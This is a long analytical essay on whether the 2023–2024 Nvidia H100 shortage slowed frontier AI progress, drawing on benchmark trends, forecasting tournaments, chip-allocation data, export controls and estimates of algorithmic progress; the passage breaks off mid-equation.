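Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation with a broader comparison. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. The curves range from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this as they added more models.

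Three of the four measures had accelerated. On those three, the most accurate predictions came from two separate lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterward. Several other accelerating curves were nearly as accurate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A general increase in chips would more likely have improved results on all kinds of tasks. WeirdML is weak evidence for this, since it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Developers also needed few extra chips for reinforcement learning at first. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 essay, predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement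 learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computation, which implies that its share started small.

Reasoning models don't explain all of the speedup in scores. Epoch AI's rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. The top score among these models rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11.1 points by the release of GPT-4.5 a year later. Part of that rise came before reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

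More chips could have caused it, but there are two other possible explanations. First, GPT-4's score is 3 points above the fitted line, so part of the flat year may reflect an unusually good model or an overestimated score. Second, reasoning models are not clearly separate from other models. Epoch AI notes that developers were using more reinforcement learning, and more computation for answering questions, at around the same time. Some of this may have improved models that weren't called reasoning models.

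None of the eight curves can represent a temporary slowdown. If progress dipped for a while and then recovered, a curve fitted to data starting just before the dip would show an acceleration. The comparison is good evidence that reasoning models affected progress, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the shortage. The models most affected by missing chips were due in the second half of 2024, when scores were rising fastest, so any slowdown then would have reduced a gain that was still large.

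### How small a delay the scores could reveal

If the best score rises 8 points a year, a developer that is three months late will be 2 points behind where it would have been, and one that is a month and a half late will be 1 point behind. At the faster rate of 14 points a year, a three-month delay leaves a developer only 3.5 points behind.

The scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-4's score a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. That range is more than nine points wide, equivalent to over a year of progress at 8 points a year. The intervals for Claude 3 Opus and the first GPT-4o are between 6 and 7 points wide. Even o1, the most precisely measured record holder of 2024, has an interval 2.8 points wide.

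Averaging over several models would help, but it would require more models than exist. The ten record-setting models without reasoning training scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If there were *n* models from before the shortage and *n* affected by it, all scattered by that much around a trend of known slope, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be 2 × √(2/*n*).

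A 2-point effect reaches two standard errors only if the standard error is 1 or less, which requires eight models in each group. A 1-point effect requires 32 models in each group.

The standard index has one record-setting model from before the shortage, GPT-4. The extended data have five, but each score has an interval at least 18 points wide. Only o1-mini and o1 set overall records in the second half of 2024, and they were the first of a new kind of model. With five models before and two after, the standard error is 2 × √(1/5 + 1/2), or about 1.7 points. The smallest detectable effect would be 3.3 points, equal to a delay of about five months. The true minimum is probably higher, because nobody knows the slope before the shortage and the early scores scatter more widely.

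Epoch AI's own prediction bands lead to a similar conclusion. At the end of June 2024, the trend line for ordinary models was at 131.3, and the 90% band for the next record ran from 125.9 to 136.6. A model on the trend line could have been released ten months late and still scored within the band.

### Forecasts from before the shortage

Researchers drew all these trend lines after the fact and could choose the starting points and curves. Forecasts recorded before the shortage avoid this weakness. The most useful set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions.

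The questions covered three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another question was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the actual outcomes.

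| Actual outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI did better than both groups expected on every question, and the superforecasters were further off.

Tournament participants also forecast how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. For 2024, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s for 72 days would take 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $57 million even at the low rental price of $2 an hour. Gemini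 1.0 Ultra took more computation than Llama 3.1 405B. Superforecasters therefore guessed too low, and the experts' figure was about right or somewhat low.

Some participants wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and others that the "days of 'easy money' may be over". One team thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August, while the tournament was still running. For the longer term, superforecasters expected spending on the largest experiment to grow 6–11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's range of 34–91%.

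The forecasters did not account for the AI boom, so their errors show only that the boom, including its chip shortage, brought faster progress than they expected. Isolating the shortage's effect would require a forecast from 2022 of how good models would become if demand rose sharply and TSMC filled every order.

Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computation. Benchmark scores that beat forecasts in 2024 or 2025 are therefore only weak evidence that anything unusual had happened. Across all 38 tournament questions with known answers, individual forecasters did worse than an extrapolation of the existing trend, and there was no evidence that even their combined median beat it.

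The dates also make a short delay hard to detect. The last of these questions were settled in mid-2025, about a year after the H100 shortage eased, so developers could have caught up by then. The Olympiad takes place only once a year, so a three-month delay to a model would have either left its result date unchanged or pushed it back a full year.

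## Developers with many chips compared with developers with few

The shortage and the boom that caused it affected the whole industry at once, so trends over time cannot show their separate effects. But access to chips varied among companies working amid the same boom. Nvidia delivered tens of thousands of H100s to some companies in 2023, while others waited most of a year. Among the largest developers, those with more chips mostly did not pull ahead in 2023 and 2024, as they should have if chips were the main limit on progress. Access to chips seems to have mattered more in determining which companies could compete at all.

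### Who received the H100s

The best-known breakdown comes from the market research firm Omdia, which credited Meta and Microsoft with about 150,000 H100s each and four other companies with about 50,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Those figures are for deliveries expected by the end of 2023, not for a single quarter, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft and Meta to Receive 3x as Many Nvidia GPUs*. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) gives most of Omdia's estimates for 2024, which cover Nvidia's whole Hopper generation (the H100, the H200 and weaker versions for China). Data Center Dynamics adds the figure for Elon Musk's companies, and Epoch AI adds the figure for Oracle.

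| Buyer | H100s, 2023 | Hopper chips, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 485,000 |
| Meta | 150,000 | 224,000 |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 50,000 | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| Tencent | 50,000 | 230,000 |
| ByteDance | | 230,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | | 200,000 |

The five American companies with a figure for 2023 took about 450,000 chips, half of the roughly 900,000 H100s that Nvidia sold that year. The Information showed Omdia's 2023 breakdown to chip experts and AI practitioners, who thought it looked "directionally accurate". Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*. Omdia's two estimates for Meta add up to 374,000, which is close to that figure.

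The gap between Meta and Google is less certain. Based on analysts' estimates for 2024, Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at 21%, Meta's at 11%, and Amazon's and Google's at 8% each. It extends these shares back to 2023 with extra uncertainty. If 900,000 chips were divided by these shares, Meta would have had about 100,000 and Google about 70,000, which makes Meta's total 1.4 times Google's rather than three times.

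Many of the chip buyers were also not the developers who used the chips. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's chips, Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's, and xAI on Oracle's until it built its own data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's share from the electrical capacity of the data centers OpenAI rented. That capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000 and 400,000 H100s.

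### How Nvidia and the cloud companies chose

The market survey *Nvidia H100 GPUs* explains that Nvidia gave each cloud company an allocation of H100s rather than selling to the highest bidder, and wanted to know who would end up using the chips. If a cloud company brought in a customer Nvidia liked, such as a startup with a well-known team, Nvidia would often supply those chips on top of the normal allocation. Buyers who committed to larger orders and paid more up front also got more chips.

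Nvidia seems to have limited its supply to companies building rival chips, although this is speculation according to the survey. The clearest beneficiary was CoreWeave, a small cloud company that Nvidia had invested in and that had no plans for its own chip. Futuriom's *Startup Profile* (2023) put it at the head of a small group of startups that Nvidia reportedly favored. By August 2023, CoreWeave reportedly had more H100s than Google's cloud business.

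The cloud companies then chose which customers to supply first. Most of Microsoft's H100s were going to OpenAI. In April 2023, before the H100 shortage had fully set in, customers were reporting waits of months to rent the older A100. *Big cloud server shortage could slow generative AI's breakneck pace* (Bourne, 2023) named OpenAI among the startups that got priority.

Nvidia and the cloud companies gave chips to developers they expected to succeed. Even if the best-supplied developers had built the best models, part of the reason could have been that suppliers were good at predicting which developers would succeed. A simple comparison of developers with many chips and developers with few is therefore likely to overstate what the chips contributed.

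### What startups and universities went without

A startup that ordered 5,000 H100s in August 2023 could expect to use 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six. Few startups ordered that many. Typical contracts with the smaller cloud companies covered a few hundred to a few thousand chips over three years and totaled $10–50 million. The Information reported that by the end of 2023, chips were so scarce that venture capital firms were offering startups access to them as a reason to accept their investment.

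Three thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would have needed almost seven months to match the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so most startups could not have trained a frontier model quickly even if their chips had arrived on time. The shortage also made training more expensive. At the $8 an hour per chip that some cloud companies advertised in 2023, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $226 million, four times as much as at the $2 rates of late 2024. Large customers on long contracts paid less than the advertised rate, but the difference was still large enough to keep some companies from attempting such a run.

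University researchers were even further from the frontier, and had been before the shortage. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) how many GPUs they could use. Of the 229 who answered, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people, or 6.6%, had more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 85.6% of all the GPUs in the survey. Respondents at large companies had more than those at small companies or universities. The survey appeared in June 2023, when TSMC's packaging orders had only just exceeded its capacity, so this inequality reflects budgets rather than a shortage of H100s. A university group with eight older GPUs could not have trained a rival to GPT-4. It might have found a method that later helped someone else train one, but nobody can measure how many such methods went undiscovered.

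### Did the best-supplied developers pull ahead?

The table compares developers' chip holdings with the size of their largest known training runs up to the end of February 2025 and their time at the top of the ECI.

| Developer | Chips | Largest known run (FLOP) | First place on the ECI, March 2023 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 | 6.4e25 (probably too low) | Until February 2024, and again from September 2024 |
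| Google | Own TPUs, plus 50,000 or more H100s in 2023 | 5.0e25 | None until the last week of March 2025 |
| Meta | 100,000–150,000 H100s in 2023 | 3.8e25 | None |
| Anthropic | Rented; paid just over 40% as much as OpenAI in 2024 | About 3e25 | Took the lead in February 2024; led from June to September 2024 |
| xAI | 100,000 H100s in its own cluster from September 2024 | 3.5e26 or 4.6e26 (Epoch AI's estimates differ) | None |

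The four established developers' largest training runs were closer in size than their chip supplies would suggest. At the end of 2024, before GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, their largest known runs were all within a factor of two, a difference smaller than the typical error in such estimates. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about a ninth of the H100s that Omdia estimated it received in 2023. Only xAI pulled ahead of the group, by using a very large share of its chips to train one model.

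Developers' rankings matched their chip supplies even less closely. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4, which had led for a year, and its Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in first place when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Grok-3 used more training compute than any earlier known model but scored 138.7 on Epoch AI's index. A week after Grok-3's release, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.6 with less than a tenth of the compute. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not be the better model, but xAI got no visible advantage from its extra compute.

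Five developers are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and only five of those match a given ranking exactly or with a single swap of neighbors. Anything short of that could easily be chance. The actual result is far from a match, but having more chips could still give a moderate advantage that a comparison this small would miss.

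OpenAI's position at the end of 2023 suggests that such an advantage existed for a while. It had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which at 40% of peak speed could have done about 3.5e26 operations in 100 days. A training run on the fivefold trend for July 2024 would have needed 1.9e26 operations, more than half of that capacity, and the chips were spread over several sites and busy serving customers. A year later, the same run would have taken about a seventh of OpenAI's capacity. More H100s in late 2023 would have made it easier to train a bigger model, but OpenAI might not have trained one, since it was putting its extra compute into smaller models and reasoning at the time.

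### Why no developer is a clean control

Google seems the developer most likely to have been unaffected, because it trains on TPUs. By September 2024, its TPUs were equivalent to about 650,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's reading of an industry report. But TPUs also need CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* reports that in 2023 Nvidia and AMD used 70–80% of that capacity and Broadcom, which works with Google on the TPU, used about 10%. At 8,000 wafers a month, Broadcom had about 800 for all its customers. Google thus had only a small share of packaging capacity, though it already had many chips from before the boom.

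If Google did have an easier time, that helped it train larger models but didn't put them at the top of the index sooner. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest known training run for 14 months, but no Google model led the index until Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google's researchers also had fewer chips than the company's total suggests. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, was using a little under half of Google's AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers and services such as recommendations. Meta also needed many of its GPUs to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

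Even Microsoft, the most favored buyer, was short of chips. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in December 2024 that the company had been "definitely constrained" that year, though by then the limit was power rather than chips. Because no developer was fully supplied, comparing Microsoft with a startup can show how the effects of a more severe shortage differed from those of a milder one, but not how much the milder shortage held back Microsoft and OpenAI.

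The companies also used their chips differently. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users to serve, and Anthropic had far fewer. Anthropic may therefore have had nearly as much compute for research as OpenAI, which would make its success less surprising. The weak results of the larger Gemini, Llama and Grok models suggest that methods differed too. A comparison of five companies can't correct for any of these problems, because the companies differ in more than five ways.

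### Chinese developers as the group with the larger dose

Chinese developers faced American export controls as well as the shortage. According to Pilz and colleagues, the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compares the best chip Nvidia could legally export with its best unrestricted chip. Under the 2022 rules, the unrestricted chip had up to 3.54 times as much computing power. The ratio reached 23.6 under the 2025 rules, then returned to 3.54 after a December 2025 agreement to allow exports of the H200.

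During the shortage, the additional scarcity Chinese developers faced was milder than those ratios suggest. By Omdia's figures, Tencent bought as many chips as Google in 2023, and Tencent and ByteDance each bought slightly more than Meta in 2024. The two Chinese companies bought the H800 and later the H20, according to heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*. The H800 was an H100 with slower links to other chips, while the H20 had less computing power. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s.

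On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese model has trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. That average is not a good estimate of the effect of having fewer chips, because some factors make it too high and others make it too low.

Some of the lag has other causes. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they would have bought fewer chips even in an open market. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. The index also can't show whether Chinese models were closer to the frontier before the controls, because it starts in 2023 and the controls began nearly two months before ChatGPT came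 out.

The lag between developers with many chips and those with few understates how much chips matter, because developers who are behind can copy. They can reproduce a published or rumored method without running all the failed experiments that led to it. They can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's essay estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the gap between the leading American developers and their poorer rivals. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

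When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, it was more than 22 months behind the frontier in training compute but less than a year behind in ability. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4e24 FLOP to train, about a fifth of the total for GPT-4, which came out 22 months earlier. Yet R1 scored more than 13 points higher than GPT-4. OpenAI had released the first reasoning models four months before R1. The frontier developer has no one to copy, unlike its followers, so a chip shortage that hit everyone would probably slow the frontier more than the Chinese lag implies for the same loss of compute.

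Chinese models' lag behind the frontier has recently narrowed, even though China's own chip production remains far behind. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download) four to seven months behind closed frontier models in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce under 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers could also smuggle chips or rent them abroad, so domestic production understates the compute they have. Still, a chip shortage alone doesn't easily explain a lag that shrank while the shortage continued.

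### Studies that treat access to compute as an experiment

A better test would use a sudden change in access to compute that was unrelated to researchers' skill. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) proposed one. In 2012 the winners of an image-recognition contest trained their neural network on GPUs, which few people had expected to work so well. This gave organizations that could afford more compute a sudden, unplanned advantage, and the study uses the date to estimate how much more large organizations then took part in AI research. The estimate assumes that nothing else favored those organizations after 2012, which is doubtful because the contest also showed which researchers were worth hiring, and large companies could pay them. The study also measures participation in research, not the quality of the best system.

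The closest study of export controls is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026). They counted how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, made their own copies, or forks, of projects related to language models. Around major American policy events, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Subtracting the American increase, to remove effects common to both countries, leaves 0.131, or about 13 extra forks a week for every 100 projects. The increase was largest around the export controls that directly restricted advanced chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

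Both findings suggest that developers adapt when chips are scarce, but they don't show that the adaptation made up for the loss. A fork takes a few seconds to make and is weak evidence of ability, and open Chinese models were becoming popular over the same years for other reasons. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) disputes that controls backfire by forcing Chinese companies to become efficient, noting that American developers with plenty of chips also work constantly to make their models cheaper.

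*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference abstract from April 2026, reports that Chinese benchmark results improved after successive rounds of controls on Nvidia's chips, but it gives no effect size. Scores were rising everywhere in those years, so one would expect Chinese results to improve whether the controls slowed progress, sped it up or had no effect.

Studies of published papers disagree about whether researchers with more compute are more influential. Hao and colleagues (2025) found that among researchers working on large general-purpose models, those with more GPUs had more success getting published and cited. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying leading NLP conferences. Neither study measured the effect of a sudden change in access to chips, and citations are a poor measure of frontier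 progress. No study has used the H100 shortage as a natural experiment.

### Entry to the race and the pace at its front

The evidence is strongest that the shortage affected who could compete. Every developer that led the index between March 2023 and March 2025 either owned huge numbers of chips or rented them from a company that did. Good methods were not enough without thousands of H100s for months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes the same pattern in China, where a company can gather enough chips for one important project, but scarcity limits how many companies reach the frontier and how many models they can train at once.

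Part of the gap between developers with many chips and those with few would have existed without the shortage, since most startups and universities could not have paid for a frontier training run. The shortage delayed companies at the back of the queue by most of a year and raised the price of renting chips for everyone without a contract.

A shortage that keeps companies out slows the frontier only if one of them would have taken the lead. There is little sign that any of the known latecomers would have. xAI, which complained most directly of a lack of chips, eventually assembled the largest cluster in the world and still did not reach first place with Grok-3. Inflection, which Nvidia had favored, used 3,500 H100s to train a model at about the level of GPT-3.5, which was already behind the frontier. If their chips had arrived three months sooner, the best available model would probably have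 been the same on almost every date. Companies that saw the queue for chips in 2023 and never started might have done better, but they produced no models to compare.

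## Estimates of how much lost compute delays AI capabilities

Release dates, training runs and test scores are too irregular to reveal a delay of a few months. The alternative is to calculate the expected delay from how late the chips were and how much of AI progress depends on having more of them. The average buyer got chips one and a half to three months late. In models of AI progress, this delays capabilities by half a month to three months, depending mainly on whether researchers also need chips to find better methods.

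### Splitting progress between compute and algorithms

Researchers combine compute and better methods into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If methods are three times as efficient as a year ago, a training run of 1e25 FLOP today is equivalent to a run of 3e25 FLOP a year ago.

Ho and colleagues found that scores on their capability scale rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore adds about the same number of points, wherever it comes from. If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year and efficiency by a factor *a*, compute's share of progress is

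ln(*g*) / (ln(*g*) + ln(*a*))

With compute growing 4.5× a year and efficiency 3×, compute's share of progress, calculated from the natural logs of those rates, is 1.50 / (1.50 + 1.10), or 58%. A developer whose compute arrives three months late, while its methods improve on schedule, loses 58% of three months' progress, or 1.7 months. A twelve-month delay sets it back about seven months.

If efficiency grows 6× a year instead, compute's share drops to 46%. The three-month delay then costs 1.4 months and the twelve-month delay 5.5.

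Even these figures may be too high, because they are based on the assumption that late chips slow all growth in training compute. Epoch AI splits that growth since 2018 into 1.69× a year from using more chips, 1.41× from faster chips and 1.53× from longer training runs. Late deliveries slow only the first two, which together account for growth of 2.4× a year, because developers can lengthen training runs without new chips. On that basis, chips that arrive three months late delay capabilities by 1.0 month instead of 1.7, at least until runs become too long to be worthwhile.

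### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023. Most later estimates are higher, and all of them are very uncertain.

Ho and colleagues made their estimate with the data behind the ECI. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the researchers isolated the effect of compute by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share data and methods but differ in compute. The researchers then subtracted the effect of compute from the gains of record-setting models and credited the rest to better methods. On the scale in their paper, the best score rose 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 would have come without any growth in compute.

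The estimated efficiency gain is about 6× a year, but it depends heavily on the Llama generation used. Using Llama 2 gives 4× and using Llama 3.1 gives 20×, with a full range of 1× to 50×.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizons instead of benchmark scores and got about 3.5×. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got 2.5×. He gave most weight to the fall in the compute needed to run, rather than train, a model that reaches a fixed score. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at 1.6× when data and model size stay the same. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the models that reached a given level of ability with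 the least compute so far.

A February 2026 essay from Epoch AI reviewed most of this work, called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gave a best guess of 10×. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula above, with training compute growing 4.5× a year.

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | | 76% |
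| Tadepalli | Mainly running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 62% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5–64× | 58% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR's time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× | 54% |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× | 46% |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 40% |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16–60× | | 27–35% |

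Much of the disagreement is over which gains to count. Gundlach leaves out better training data, which may be the largest source of gains, according to the Epoch AI essay. MIRI's figure includes distilled models. Distillation helps a company catch up but can't produce a model better than any before, so MIRI's figure is a poor measure of frontier progress.

The highest estimate is almost 40 times the lowest, but this disagreement has a much smaller effect on the predicted delay because progress depends on logarithms. Across the estimates, a three-month compute delay would set AI progress back by 0.8 to 2.3 months.

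Two other sources disagree more directly about what drives the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes gains at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold in its data, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. On a log scale, compute accounts for 81% of the combined growth in the two. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) that most progress in the previous two years had come from better algorithms, and that a new model trained with GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than the best models at the time.

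For 2023 and 2024, Greenblatt's view fits the evidence better, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet easily beat GPT-4 with less than twice its estimated compute. Chips may still have mattered, because the largest known training run grew slowly in those years and compute had little chance to contribute. The formula requires the share of progress that compute would have supplied if chips had been delivered on time, which nobody observed.

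### Methods that only pay off at scale

All of these calculations assume that the number of chips a developer has doesn't affect when better methods arrive or how well they work. There is good reason to doubt both assumptions.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without each of several well-known improvements. Together, these improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten.

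The researchers then compared the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, with the LSTM, the leading design before it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. When the researchers extrapolated to the much larger models of 2023, they could account for a gain in efficiency of about 3,400-fold. Two changes that help more as compute grows made up 88% of that gain on a log scale: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

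If this is right, some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from having more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles only about every 13 months at a fixed, small amount of compute, compared with every 8 months in the usual estimate. Attributing the difference to compute raises compute's share of progress to about 75%. A three-month delay in compute would then delay AI capabilities by 2.2 months.

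That estimate is rough. The experiments used at most about 1e18 FLOP, roughly a twenty-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating far beyond that scale. Both of the big changes also came before the shortage, and the methods developers found in 2023 and 2024 may behave differently.

### Experiments use most of the compute

Researchers also need chips to find new methods. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024 from reports of figures the company had shown investors. About $1.8 billion went to running models for users and $5 billion to research and development. The final training runs of the models it released cost about $500 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives their share of the research and development total as 9.6%. The rest paid for experiments,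 artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

The OpenAI figures include projections for the last quarter of 2024 and an assumption about how the company spread its research costs over several years. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the operations than of the spending.

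A company that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs can easily keep those runs at full size during a shortage. If it expected 100 units of compute, gets 80, and still spends 10 on final runs, the compute left for everything else falls from 90 units to 70, a cut of 22%. Epoch AI made the same point about a possible slowdown in investment, saying that developers could keep training runs growing 5× a year for another one or two years by shifting compute from other uses. The shortage may therefore have reduced experiments more than it reduced the size of training runs, though the largest runs had fallen behind the trend by mid-2024.

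A lost experiment matters less if researchers can make up for it by thinking harder. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that they mostly can't. One of his examples is multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. Its inventors tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. According to the Epoch AI essay on algorithmic progress, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

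Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks people can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organizations can run the largest experiments. DeepSeek offers some support for this. While export controls limited its access to the best chips, it trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson replies that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at scale, and that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now involve hundreds of H100s.

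Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how easily research compute and researchers can substitute for each other range from not at all to fairly easily. The estimates of easier substitution seem more relevant to a shortage like that of 2023. A team that loses a fifth of its compute will cancel the experiments it expects least from, so it should lose less than a fifth of its discoveries. This would not hold for a team that lost nearly all its chips.

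If finding new methods depended entirely on chips, training runs and discoveries would both come three months late, and so would the capabilities they produce.

### Lags between chips and capabilities

A loss of experiments takes time to affect the best models. Greenblatt guessed in the Redwood Research post that "maybe 2-3 years" would pass between a slowdown in compute growth and a slowdown in AI progress. A comment on the online essay *Slowdown After 2028* gives two reasons for such a lag. Developers need time to learn how to use a much larger cluster well, so they can keep making gains after it stops growing. Diminishing returns also set in only gradually when research continues on a fixed stock of chips. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed if all growth in compute and hiring stopped.

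The loss from running fewer experiments builds up slowly. Suppose a developer runs 20% fewer experiments and finds algorithmic improvements 20% more slowly as a result. After three months, it has lost 0.6 months of algorithmic progress. If algorithms supply 42% of all progress, this sets capabilities back by about a week. After a year, the developer has lost 2.4 months of algorithmic progress, which sets capabilities back by one month. Smaller training runs add to this delay, and their effect appears sooner, in the models due in the second half of 2024.

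With a lag of two to three years, the effect of missing chips from mid-2023 would appear between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Scores from 2023 and 2024 could then look normal even if the shortage did real damage, so the lack of a clear slowdown in those years is weak evidence that it did none. Later scores are little more useful. By 2025 developers had far more chips and had started training reasoning models, and a loss of a month or two would be hard to detect while capabilities were changing rapidly.

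The lag may also have reduced the shortage's effect on progress. Greenblatt and the commenter were discussing a lasting slowdown, but in 2023 the total supply of chips was still growing several-fold a year, and the H100 shortage eased after about twelve months. If developers had a year or two of unused gains from the chips they already owned, they could have relied on those gains until deliveries caught up.

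### Forecasts of time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to predict how scarce compute would affect a measure of capability. Their model starts from two assumptions. METR's time horizon depends only on effective compute, and better methods come from experiments according to the equation

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

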